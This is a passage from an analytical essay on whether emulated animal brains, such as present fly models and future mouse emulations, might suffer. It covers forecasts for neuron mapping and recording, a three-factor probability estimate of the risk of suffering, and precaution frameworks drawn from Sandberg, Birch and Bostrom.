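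The survey's 10% row matters as well as the medians for judging risk, because people normally pay attention to a serious danger before it is more likely than not. On these figures, there is a 10% chance of a fully convincing worm emulation by 2035 and a 10% chance of a fully convincing mouse emulation by 2045, which is less than two decades away.

### Cheaper maps and scarce recordings

The cost of mapping has fallen steeply. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome, about $214 for the fly and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched, and still cost around $1,000 each. Schons calculates that the price would have to drop to about $10 per neuron to map a mouse brain for a billion dollars, and to about one cent to map a human brain for the same amount.

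Recording the activity of living neurons is a harder problem. Researchers can record 70–80% of a larval zebrafish's neurons, but only about once a second. In mice, they can record no more than 1–2%. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample perhaps five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings a second. Microscopes can now record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second, 700 times the current rate.

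Those figures imply that recording capacity has doubled roughly every 2.8 years. If this continued, it would cover a whole mouse brain in about 26 years. Schons's own range is 20 to 50 years. The trend may not continue so smoothly, because light doesn't reach neurons deep in a mouse's brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

A fly's brain is small enough to image almost whole, at 28 frames a second in one recent experiment, but its neurons are so tightly packed that they blur together in the images. Better resolution could remove this obstacle much sooner than anyone could record a whole mouse brain.

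A possible shortcut is to train software to predict how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Researchers would record neural activity in small samples of brain, map the same tissue, and train the software to match the recordings to the maps. Schons calls the idea speculative and unproven. If it worked, it would be the kind of neuroscience breakthrough that is associated with little warning in Sandberg's model.

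The shortage of recordings is a better argument against accurate emulations than against emulations that can suffer, because a badly tuned model could still have the functions that suffering requires.

### Whether AI is speeding up the work

The clearest speed-up so far is in proofreading. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, which learned the shapes of real neurons from thousands of human-checked examples and rejects implausible joins. Schons's figures imply that it raises throughput 84-fold, from about 800 to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If costs fell in proportion, the Wellcome Trust's estimate of $7–21 billion for proofreading a mouse brain would drop to about $80–250 million.

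Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process this much. Technicians still have to fix, stain and image tissue, the chemical reactions take a set amount of time, and a delay at one step holds up the later steps.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), an online analysis, puts numbers on this objection. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, arrives tomorrow. It would make tracing and proofreading almost free, but three largely physical stages would remain:

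1. Growing neurons in dishes and measuring how they change would take 3 to 12 months.
2. Scanning a mouse brain and checking its emulation would take 2 to 4 months.
3. Scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

Done one after another, these stages would take 7 to 20 months. According to the analysis, human emulation could arrive several years after AGI, but probably not as soon as several months after. The analysis also puts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, which could bring human emulation forward to the 2030s or 2040s if anyone still wanted to pay for it. Scanning should be far less of an obstacle for a fly because its brain is so much smaller.

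A forecast of "decades" for human emulation partly depends on forecasts about AI, which have been changing quickly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now put AGI in the 2030s. In the largest expert survey they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task became 13 years earlier from one round to the next, and is now 2047. The neuroscientists gave their dates for emulation in 2024 and could easily have changed their minds since.

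"Decades away" is a reasonable forecast for a human upload, unless AI transforms research first. It is plausible but far from certain for an accurate mouse emulation. It is not a safe assumption for a fly model with the functions that suffering might require.

### Whether preparation can wait

Suppose the forecast is right anyway. Whether a team can wait then depends on how long preparation takes:

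latest safe start = earliest plausible arrival − preparation time

If welfare tests and rules for emulated mice take 15 years to develop, work that starts in 2026 will finish in 2041. The surveyed neuroscientists' median estimates put the chance that someone will have emulated a mouse by then at less than 10%. Work that starts in 2040 will finish in 2055, halfway between the dates they gave for a 10% and a 50% chance, so the chance of being too late is about 30%. The 15-year figure is invented, but the example shows that there can be good reason to start now even if the median estimate is decades away.

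Preparation could take a long time. Sandberg thought adapting to human emulation might take decades of global effort. The tests are also at an early stage. The field has no agreed standard even for fidelity, and the indicator method doesn't cover suffering.

In 2015 the Harvard Political Review concluded that there would be "plenty of time" to work out the ethics, but that time helps only if someone uses it. PETA had not considered simulated animals then, and as far as its spokeswoman knew, neither had the Humane Society. Eleven years later, Eon had no welfare policy when it announced its fly emulation.

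Another reason to start early is that habits become hard to change. A laboratory that has run a model thousands of times a day for years without review will have built its software, budgets and published methods around doing so. If evidence then emerged that the model might suffer, accepting it would require expensive changes and cast doubt on past work. People do start to take account of beings they once disregarded, as the United Kingdom did with crabs and doctors did with newborns, but both changes came long after the practices in question began.

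Copying makes a late response even worse. Sandberg uses the word "overshoot" for the number of emulations that a million dollars can run when the first one works. If hardware is what limits human brain emulation, that number would be one at most. But if a $1,000 laptop can run a fly emulation, a million dollars would run a thousand of them from the first day, with no period of small-scale use in which to notice a problem.

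There is also a serious case for waiting. A rule written today might use the wrong criterion. A limit based on the number of neurons, for example, could restrict a harmless slab of simulated cortex but not a small model organised like a whole animal. Even modest paperwork could slow down such a small field, and treating simulations as possibly sentient might push scientists back to using living animals. Larson also expected discussion to become easier as researchers learned how neural activity relates to mental behaviour, which they do partly by building these models.

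These are good reasons not to ban or heavily restrict present models on the basis of guesses, but much weaker reasons to postpone research on welfare tests. That research restricts nobody and would let later rules rely less on guesswork. It also takes a team little effort to record which functions its model has.

Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AGI, where dates are just as uncertain. They suggest planning for a range of futures and choosing in advance which observable events will trigger a reassessment. For a fly model, the event might be the first run in which hunger changes how the model responds to a threat, or in which one bad experience makes it more cautious about unrelated choices. Such a trigger works whether the event happens in 2028 or 2060, but someone has to develop a reliable test for it beforehand.

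## Weighing the four grounds for a particular project

Most teams have more than one reason to doubt that their model can suffer. They may have some doubt that software can feel, and much more doubt that their own model copied what matters. To judge the combined strength of these doubts, a team can roughly estimate the probability that each one is wrong and multiply the estimates.

### Multiplying three probabilities

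P(model can suffer) = P(software) × P(animal) × P(copy)

- P(software) is the chance that a perfect copy of a suffering animal would also suffer when it ran on the team's kind of computer.
- P(animal) is the chance that the living animal can suffer, supposing that software can.
- P(copy) is the chance that this model keeps whatever the animal's suffering depends on, supposing that both of the above are true.

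The suppositions affect the estimates. To estimate P(copy) for a fly model, for example, you have to imagine learning that flies do suffer. This would make theories on which suffering requires little machinery more credible.

Timing does not belong in the formula when a model is already running. For a planned model, the product gives the risk if someone builds it, which is what the builders need to know, so the formula also leaves out the chance that anyone will build it by 2045.

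The formula also covers only suffering that a model inherits from the animal. If engineers have added a large program of their own, or if a faulty copy might have experiences that the animal lacks, the team has to assess that risk separately and add it to the formula's result.

### A fly model and a mouse emulation

The inputs below are illustrative. They fit the evidence in the earlier sections loosely, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

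| | P(software) | P(animal) | P(copy) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present fly model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.00015 |
| Faithful mouse emulation | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.14 |

The fly model has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of being able to suffer and the mouse emulation about a 1 in 7 chance, which is roughly 950 times as high. Most of this gap arises because the mouse emulation is a faithful copy and the fly model a crude one, which accounts for a factor of 300. The difference between flies and mice accounts for a factor of about 3.

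The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input changed | Fly model | Mouse emulation |
|---|---|---|
| P(software), from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.00003 to 0.00027 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| P(animal), from 0.1 to 0.6 for the fly and 0.9 to 0.99 for the mouse | 0.00005 to 0.0003 | 0.14 to 0.15 |
| P(copy), from 0.0001 to 0.02 for the fly and 0.05 to 0.8 for the mouse | 0.000015 to 0.003 | 0.02 to 0.38 |

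A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. Someone who accepts a P(copy) of 0.001 for the fly model should therefore put its risk at no more than 0.001, even if they are certain that software can feel and that flies suffer. A team with such a model should focus on what the model contains, because arguing about Searle will hardly change the estimate.

But 0.001 is a more confident estimate than it looks. On the undemanding theory, an inner state is enough for suffering if harm causes it and it drives avoidance. Suppose someone gives this theory a 1% chance of being true and the fly model a 50% chance of having such a state. The theory alone then adds 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0025 to the risk, about 17 times the whole estimate in the table. To keep P(copy) at 0.001, they would have to give the theory less than a 0.06% chance. Some people will be that sure the theory is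 wrong, but they should recognize that their estimate depends on that certainty.

P(copy) is also the input that modellers can change by themselves, without any new discovery about flies or consciousness. If they gave the fly hunger, lasting memories and a working sense of its body, and P(copy) rose to 0.1, the risk would rise a hundredfold to 0.015.

### Ten thousand runs of the same model

Suppose a laboratory runs the fly model 10,000 times, and each run includes something that would make a fly suffer if flies can suffer. The expected number of runs that involve suffering is 10,000 × 0.00015 = 1.5.

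If the runs are identical, either all three conditions hold and every run suffers, or at least one condition fails and none does. The chance that all 10,000 suffer is 0.015%, so the expected number that suffer is 1.5. The expected number would be the same if the runs were independent of one another, but the chance that at least one suffered would be about 78%.

The runs all depend on the same three facts, so years of running a model without noticing a problem don't count as thousands of independent successful tests. For the same reason, cutting the runs from 10,000 to 1,000 lowers the expected number of runs with suffering from 1.5 to 0.15 but leaves the chance of any suffering at 0.015%. The cut only reduces how much suffering there would be if it occurred.

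Different models are linked too. If no software can feel, then the fly model, the mouse emulation and every uploaded human feel nothing.

Judged by the expected number that suffer, 10,000 runs of the fly model are about as worrying as ten or eleven mouse emulations. This comparison treats a fly's suffering as equal to a mouse's, which many people would reject. It also assumes, as Bostrom and Shulman do, that an identical second run produces a second experience, which other philosophers dispute.

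### Mistakes in combining the grounds

Doubts about grain are easy to count twice. Suppose a team thinks there is a 40% chance that suffering depends on molecular detail, which its model leaves out, and has no other doubts about software or the copy. It should put P(software) at 1, since it thinks a simulated copy with all the molecules would suffer, and P(copy) at 0.6. If it also lowers P(software) to 0.6 because "a simulation isn't the real thing", the product of the two falls from 0.6 to 0.36. Only doubts that would remain for a perfect copy belong in P(software). Similarly, if a team thinks a worm has too few neurons to suffer, it should lower P(animal) but not P(copy).

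Another mistake is to switch grounds whenever one fails. A company might tell a critic that its fly is only software. When the critic points out that its investors hope to upload themselves, the company says that flies don't feel. When the critic brings up the research on insects, the company says that the model is crude. When the next version has hunger and a memory, the company says that conscious software is decades away.

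The company can reasonably have several doubts, since the formula combines them, but it is wrong to keep giving up grounds without changing its estimate of the risk, as it does now. If it accepts that P(software) is 0.9 instead of 0.1, that estimate has to become nine times as high. An ethics board can keep the company from leaving its estimate unchanged by asking for all three numbers at the start and writing them down.

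A verdict about worms doesn't carry over to mice. Birch expects that if OpenWorm had succeeded, researchers would have gone on to flies, zebrafish and mice. A team that had run worm emulations for years without concern could easily keep the same habits when it moved on to mice. If it also kept a P(animal) of 0.05, it would put the mouse emulation's risk at 0.0075, a nineteenth of the figure that the inputs above give.

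Behaviour is misleading when engineers have programmed it. Birch describes robotic patients at Imperial College London that show human expressions of pain when someone presses on them, so that medical trainees can learn how much force to use. These expressions are no evidence of pain, because the designers simply linked them to pressure. Birch thinks emulations are different, and that behaviour we find convincing in an animal should also convince us in a neuron-by-neuron copy of it.

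This applies only where the copied neurons produce the behaviour. In 2014 OpenWorm installed an early model in a Lego robot, with a sonar sensor in place of the worm's sense of touch and electric motors in place of its muscles. The robot stopped when something stimulated its nose, although nobody had programmed it to. This behaviour is weak evidence about the wiring. When trained controllers make a simulated fly groom itself, the graceful leg movements are evidence about the controllers rather than the wiring.

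The mistake can also lead people to dismiss the risk. The body of Eon's fly can't yet escape, so its failure to flee is no reason to think the fly isn't suffering.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

These probabilities are invented, and writing 0.00015 makes a guess look like a measurement. Birch says that people have their own degrees of belief about cases like these but don't agree on precise probabilities. He would let a panel hear estimates of risk, but he opposes letting anyone's subjective probabilities determine what to do.

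Replacing the numbers with words can make the risk easier to dismiss. British officials often use a yardstick on which a chance of 10 to 20% is "highly unlikely" and nothing below 40% is a "realistic possibility". On that scale, a 1 in 7 chance that the mouse emulation can suffer is "highly unlikely", although a chance of serious harm that high would worry most people. Birch uses the yardstick as an example of standard wording, but thinks its threshold for a realistic possibility is too high.

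The mouse emulation has a higher risk than the fly model across the full range of inputs in the table above. If we set every input to its lowest value and then to its highest, the fly model's risk runs from one in a million to about 1%, and the mouse emulation's from about 0.5% to 71%. These ranges overlap only because they allow P(software) to differ between the two models. It has to be the same for both, and for any given value of it, the lowest estimate for the mouse is almost four times the highest for the fly.

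The calculation can rank projects and show which doubt affects the result most, even though it can't give a trustworthy figure for any project. It also exposes inconsistency, for example when a company uses one value of P(software) for its fly emulation and another for emulations of its customers.

### Sandberg's default

Sandberg proposed a way to proceed without estimating anything. He told Live Science that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it. He thought we might start to get useful information once we could ask an emulated human whether it was conscious and in pain. But animals will be emulated before humans, and they can't answer such questions.

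His principle of analogy is therefore to treat an emulation like the original animal unless there is evidence against doing so. In the formula, this sets P(software) and P(copy) to 1 until someone shows otherwise. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* says the principle implies that mistreating a virtual animal would be just as wrong as mistreating a real one in a laboratory.

A team can use the exception for countervailing evidence to argue that the default doesn't apply to the present fly model, because the model is silent without input, unlike a living brain. A team with a faithful mouse emulation couldn't make that argument, because the emulation's activity would match the animal's. It is sensible that the default becomes harder to avoid as models improve.

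Sandberg also made an argument that doesn't depend on whether the software feels. He wrote that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching an emulated one. Because this argument is about the person doing the pinching, it has little force against a scientist who activates pain neurons for a good reason and takes no pleasure in it.

The main weakness of the default is that people often treat the corresponding animal badly. Few laboratory rules protect flies, and Chomanski notes that the main American animal welfare law excludes the rats and mice that scientists use most. The philosopher Susan Schneider makes a similar proposal, to give possibly conscious AI the same legal protection as other sentient beings, and Birch raises this problem for it. Equal treatment would leave an emulated rat unprotected wherever laboratory rats are unprotected.

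### Birch's proportionate precautions

Birch's framework starts from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through negligence. Suffering isn't gratuitous if it happens during a defensible activity despite proportionate attempts to prevent it. Once a system is a sentience candidate, it is negligent to create risks of suffering for it without asking which precautions would be proportionate.

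He suggests four tests for a proposed precaution:

1. **Permissibility in principle.** It must be compatible with human rights and with values that people share.
2. **Adequacy.** It must reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, reduce it as much as any permissible option would.
3. **Reasonable necessity.** It must not impose costs beyond those needed for adequacy.
4. **Consistency.** It must fit with how we handle comparable risks, and it mustn't create a new risk serious enough to justify undoing it.

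The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Birch thinks this deserves discussion and that some kind of moratorium is probably the safest option, but suspects it goes beyond what is reasonably necessary. It would almost certainly be excessive for a fly model with a risk of about 1 in 6,700. A faithful mouse emulation is a much harder case, and depends on whether milder measures would be adequate.

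Deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires value judgments, so Birch wants a panel of about 150 ordinary citizens to decide, with experts estimating how much each option would reduce the risk. A laboratory could use a small panel that includes some people from outside science. A lead researcher with no time for either could at least ask whether the decision would convince such a panel, though Birch calls this a poor substitute.

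Sandberg gives a team a default assumption, and Birch gives it a procedure for deciding what to do. The two approaches have similar implications for a faithful mouse emulation and differ most over present fly models. A team can drop Sandberg's assumption altogether if there is countervailing evidence. Under Birch's "run-ahead principle", however, rules should stay ahead of what current technology requires and take account of where it is plausibly going.

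Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, assume that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests. A 14% chance clearly meets that standard, but whether 0.015% does is debatable. They also point out that nobody yet has an incentive to discount the interests of human emulations, because useful ones aren't imminent. This gives a team good reason to choose its precautions before its model becomes valuable.

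### Precautions a team can take

Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, compares careless developers to two pest exterminators who have sealed a building. One hears what might be a knock from inside. The other says it might have been the wind and that, since they can't be sure, they may as well start fumigating. Bostrom argues that uncertainty is a reason to take precautions, especially easy and inexpensive ones. He suggests adapting the "three Rs" of animal research: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used and refine the methods to cause less distress.

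Emulation has an advantage over living tissue in refinement. Sandberg told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers might be "way better than real painkillers", and modellers who use them don't have to worry about doses or side effects. A team that leaves out pain signals should still check that no experiment activates neurons further along the pain pathway, since this could produce the same state as the missing signals.

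Virtual painkillers deal only with pain. An emulated mouse could also be frightened, hungry or bored, and Sandberg's list of problems includes a blindingly monotonous environment. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on one of his talks, suggests that virtual worlds might be too dull and need improving.

A team can reduce the number of runs by working out in advance how many it needs and by sharing the recordings so that other laboratories don't repeat the same runs. It can also set the program to stop a run when activity linked to distress lasts too long. Stopping a run might harm an emulation, but probably less than killing harms an animal. Sandberg points out that death is bad partly because it is irreversible, but a team can save an emulation's state and restart it later.

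At a review point, a team repeats the calculation because the model has changed. For a fly model, the team could agree that someone must re-estimate P(copy) before they run any new version that adds lasting memories, neuromodulators, a need such as hunger, or a working sense of the body.

Birch's tentative code of practice would add outside scrutiny. It would require an independent panel to evaluate the reasons for the work, and teams to disclose how many possibly sentient systems they create. If a model did something that counts as a sign of sentience in animals, the team would have to publish the finding immediately.

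Chomanski doubts that such oversight would work well. There is little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect research subjects, companies could gain influence over whoever grants licences, and emulated animals can't complain or leave. Among other proposals, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep part of the damages. This would pay people to look for abuse, though Chomanski admits that they would also profit from it. These are reasons to publish as much as possible, so that protection doesn't depend entirely on one board.

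### Whether precaution would send researchers back to living animals

PETA's Justin Goodman told the Harvard Political Review that the organisation always gives animals "the benefit of the doubt". The magazine warned that giving simulations the same benefit might encourage scientists to keep testing on living animals. The objection is serious, and Birch's consistency test requires a panel to consider it.

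Suppose an experiment would hurt a living mouse, and would feel just as bad to an emulation if the emulation can suffer. The chance of suffering is 0.95 for the living mouse and about 0.14 for the emulation. Using the emulation therefore causes less expected suffering as long as the laboratory does no more than six runs for each mouse spared.

P(animal) cancels out of this comparison, because it applies equally to the animal and to its copy. The break-even number of runs is:

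1 / (P(software) × P(copy))

For the mouse this is 1 / (0.5 × 0.3), or about 6.7 runs for each living mouse. For the present fly model it is 1 / (0.5 × 0.001), or 2,000 runs for each living fly. A laboratory choosing between living flies and the model therefore doesn't have to settle whether flies feel. On these inputs, a rule that made it go back to living flies would usually do more harm than good.

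But the number of runs can reverse the result. OpenWorm's Stephen Larson looked forward to studying thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. If a laboratory replaced 50 living mice with 5,000 runs, the expected number of sufferers would rise from about 48 to about 710, even with an 86% chance that none of the emulations suffered. Limiting the number of runs would prevent this without requiring a return to living mice.

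Emulation research also kills animals before it saves any. Sandberg has pointed out that modellers will probably have to experiment on laboratory animals to make their simulations accurate. A board should count those animals and ask the team to show which experiments on living mice the emulation has replaced. If the laboratory still uses as many mice as before, the emulation only adds to the risk.
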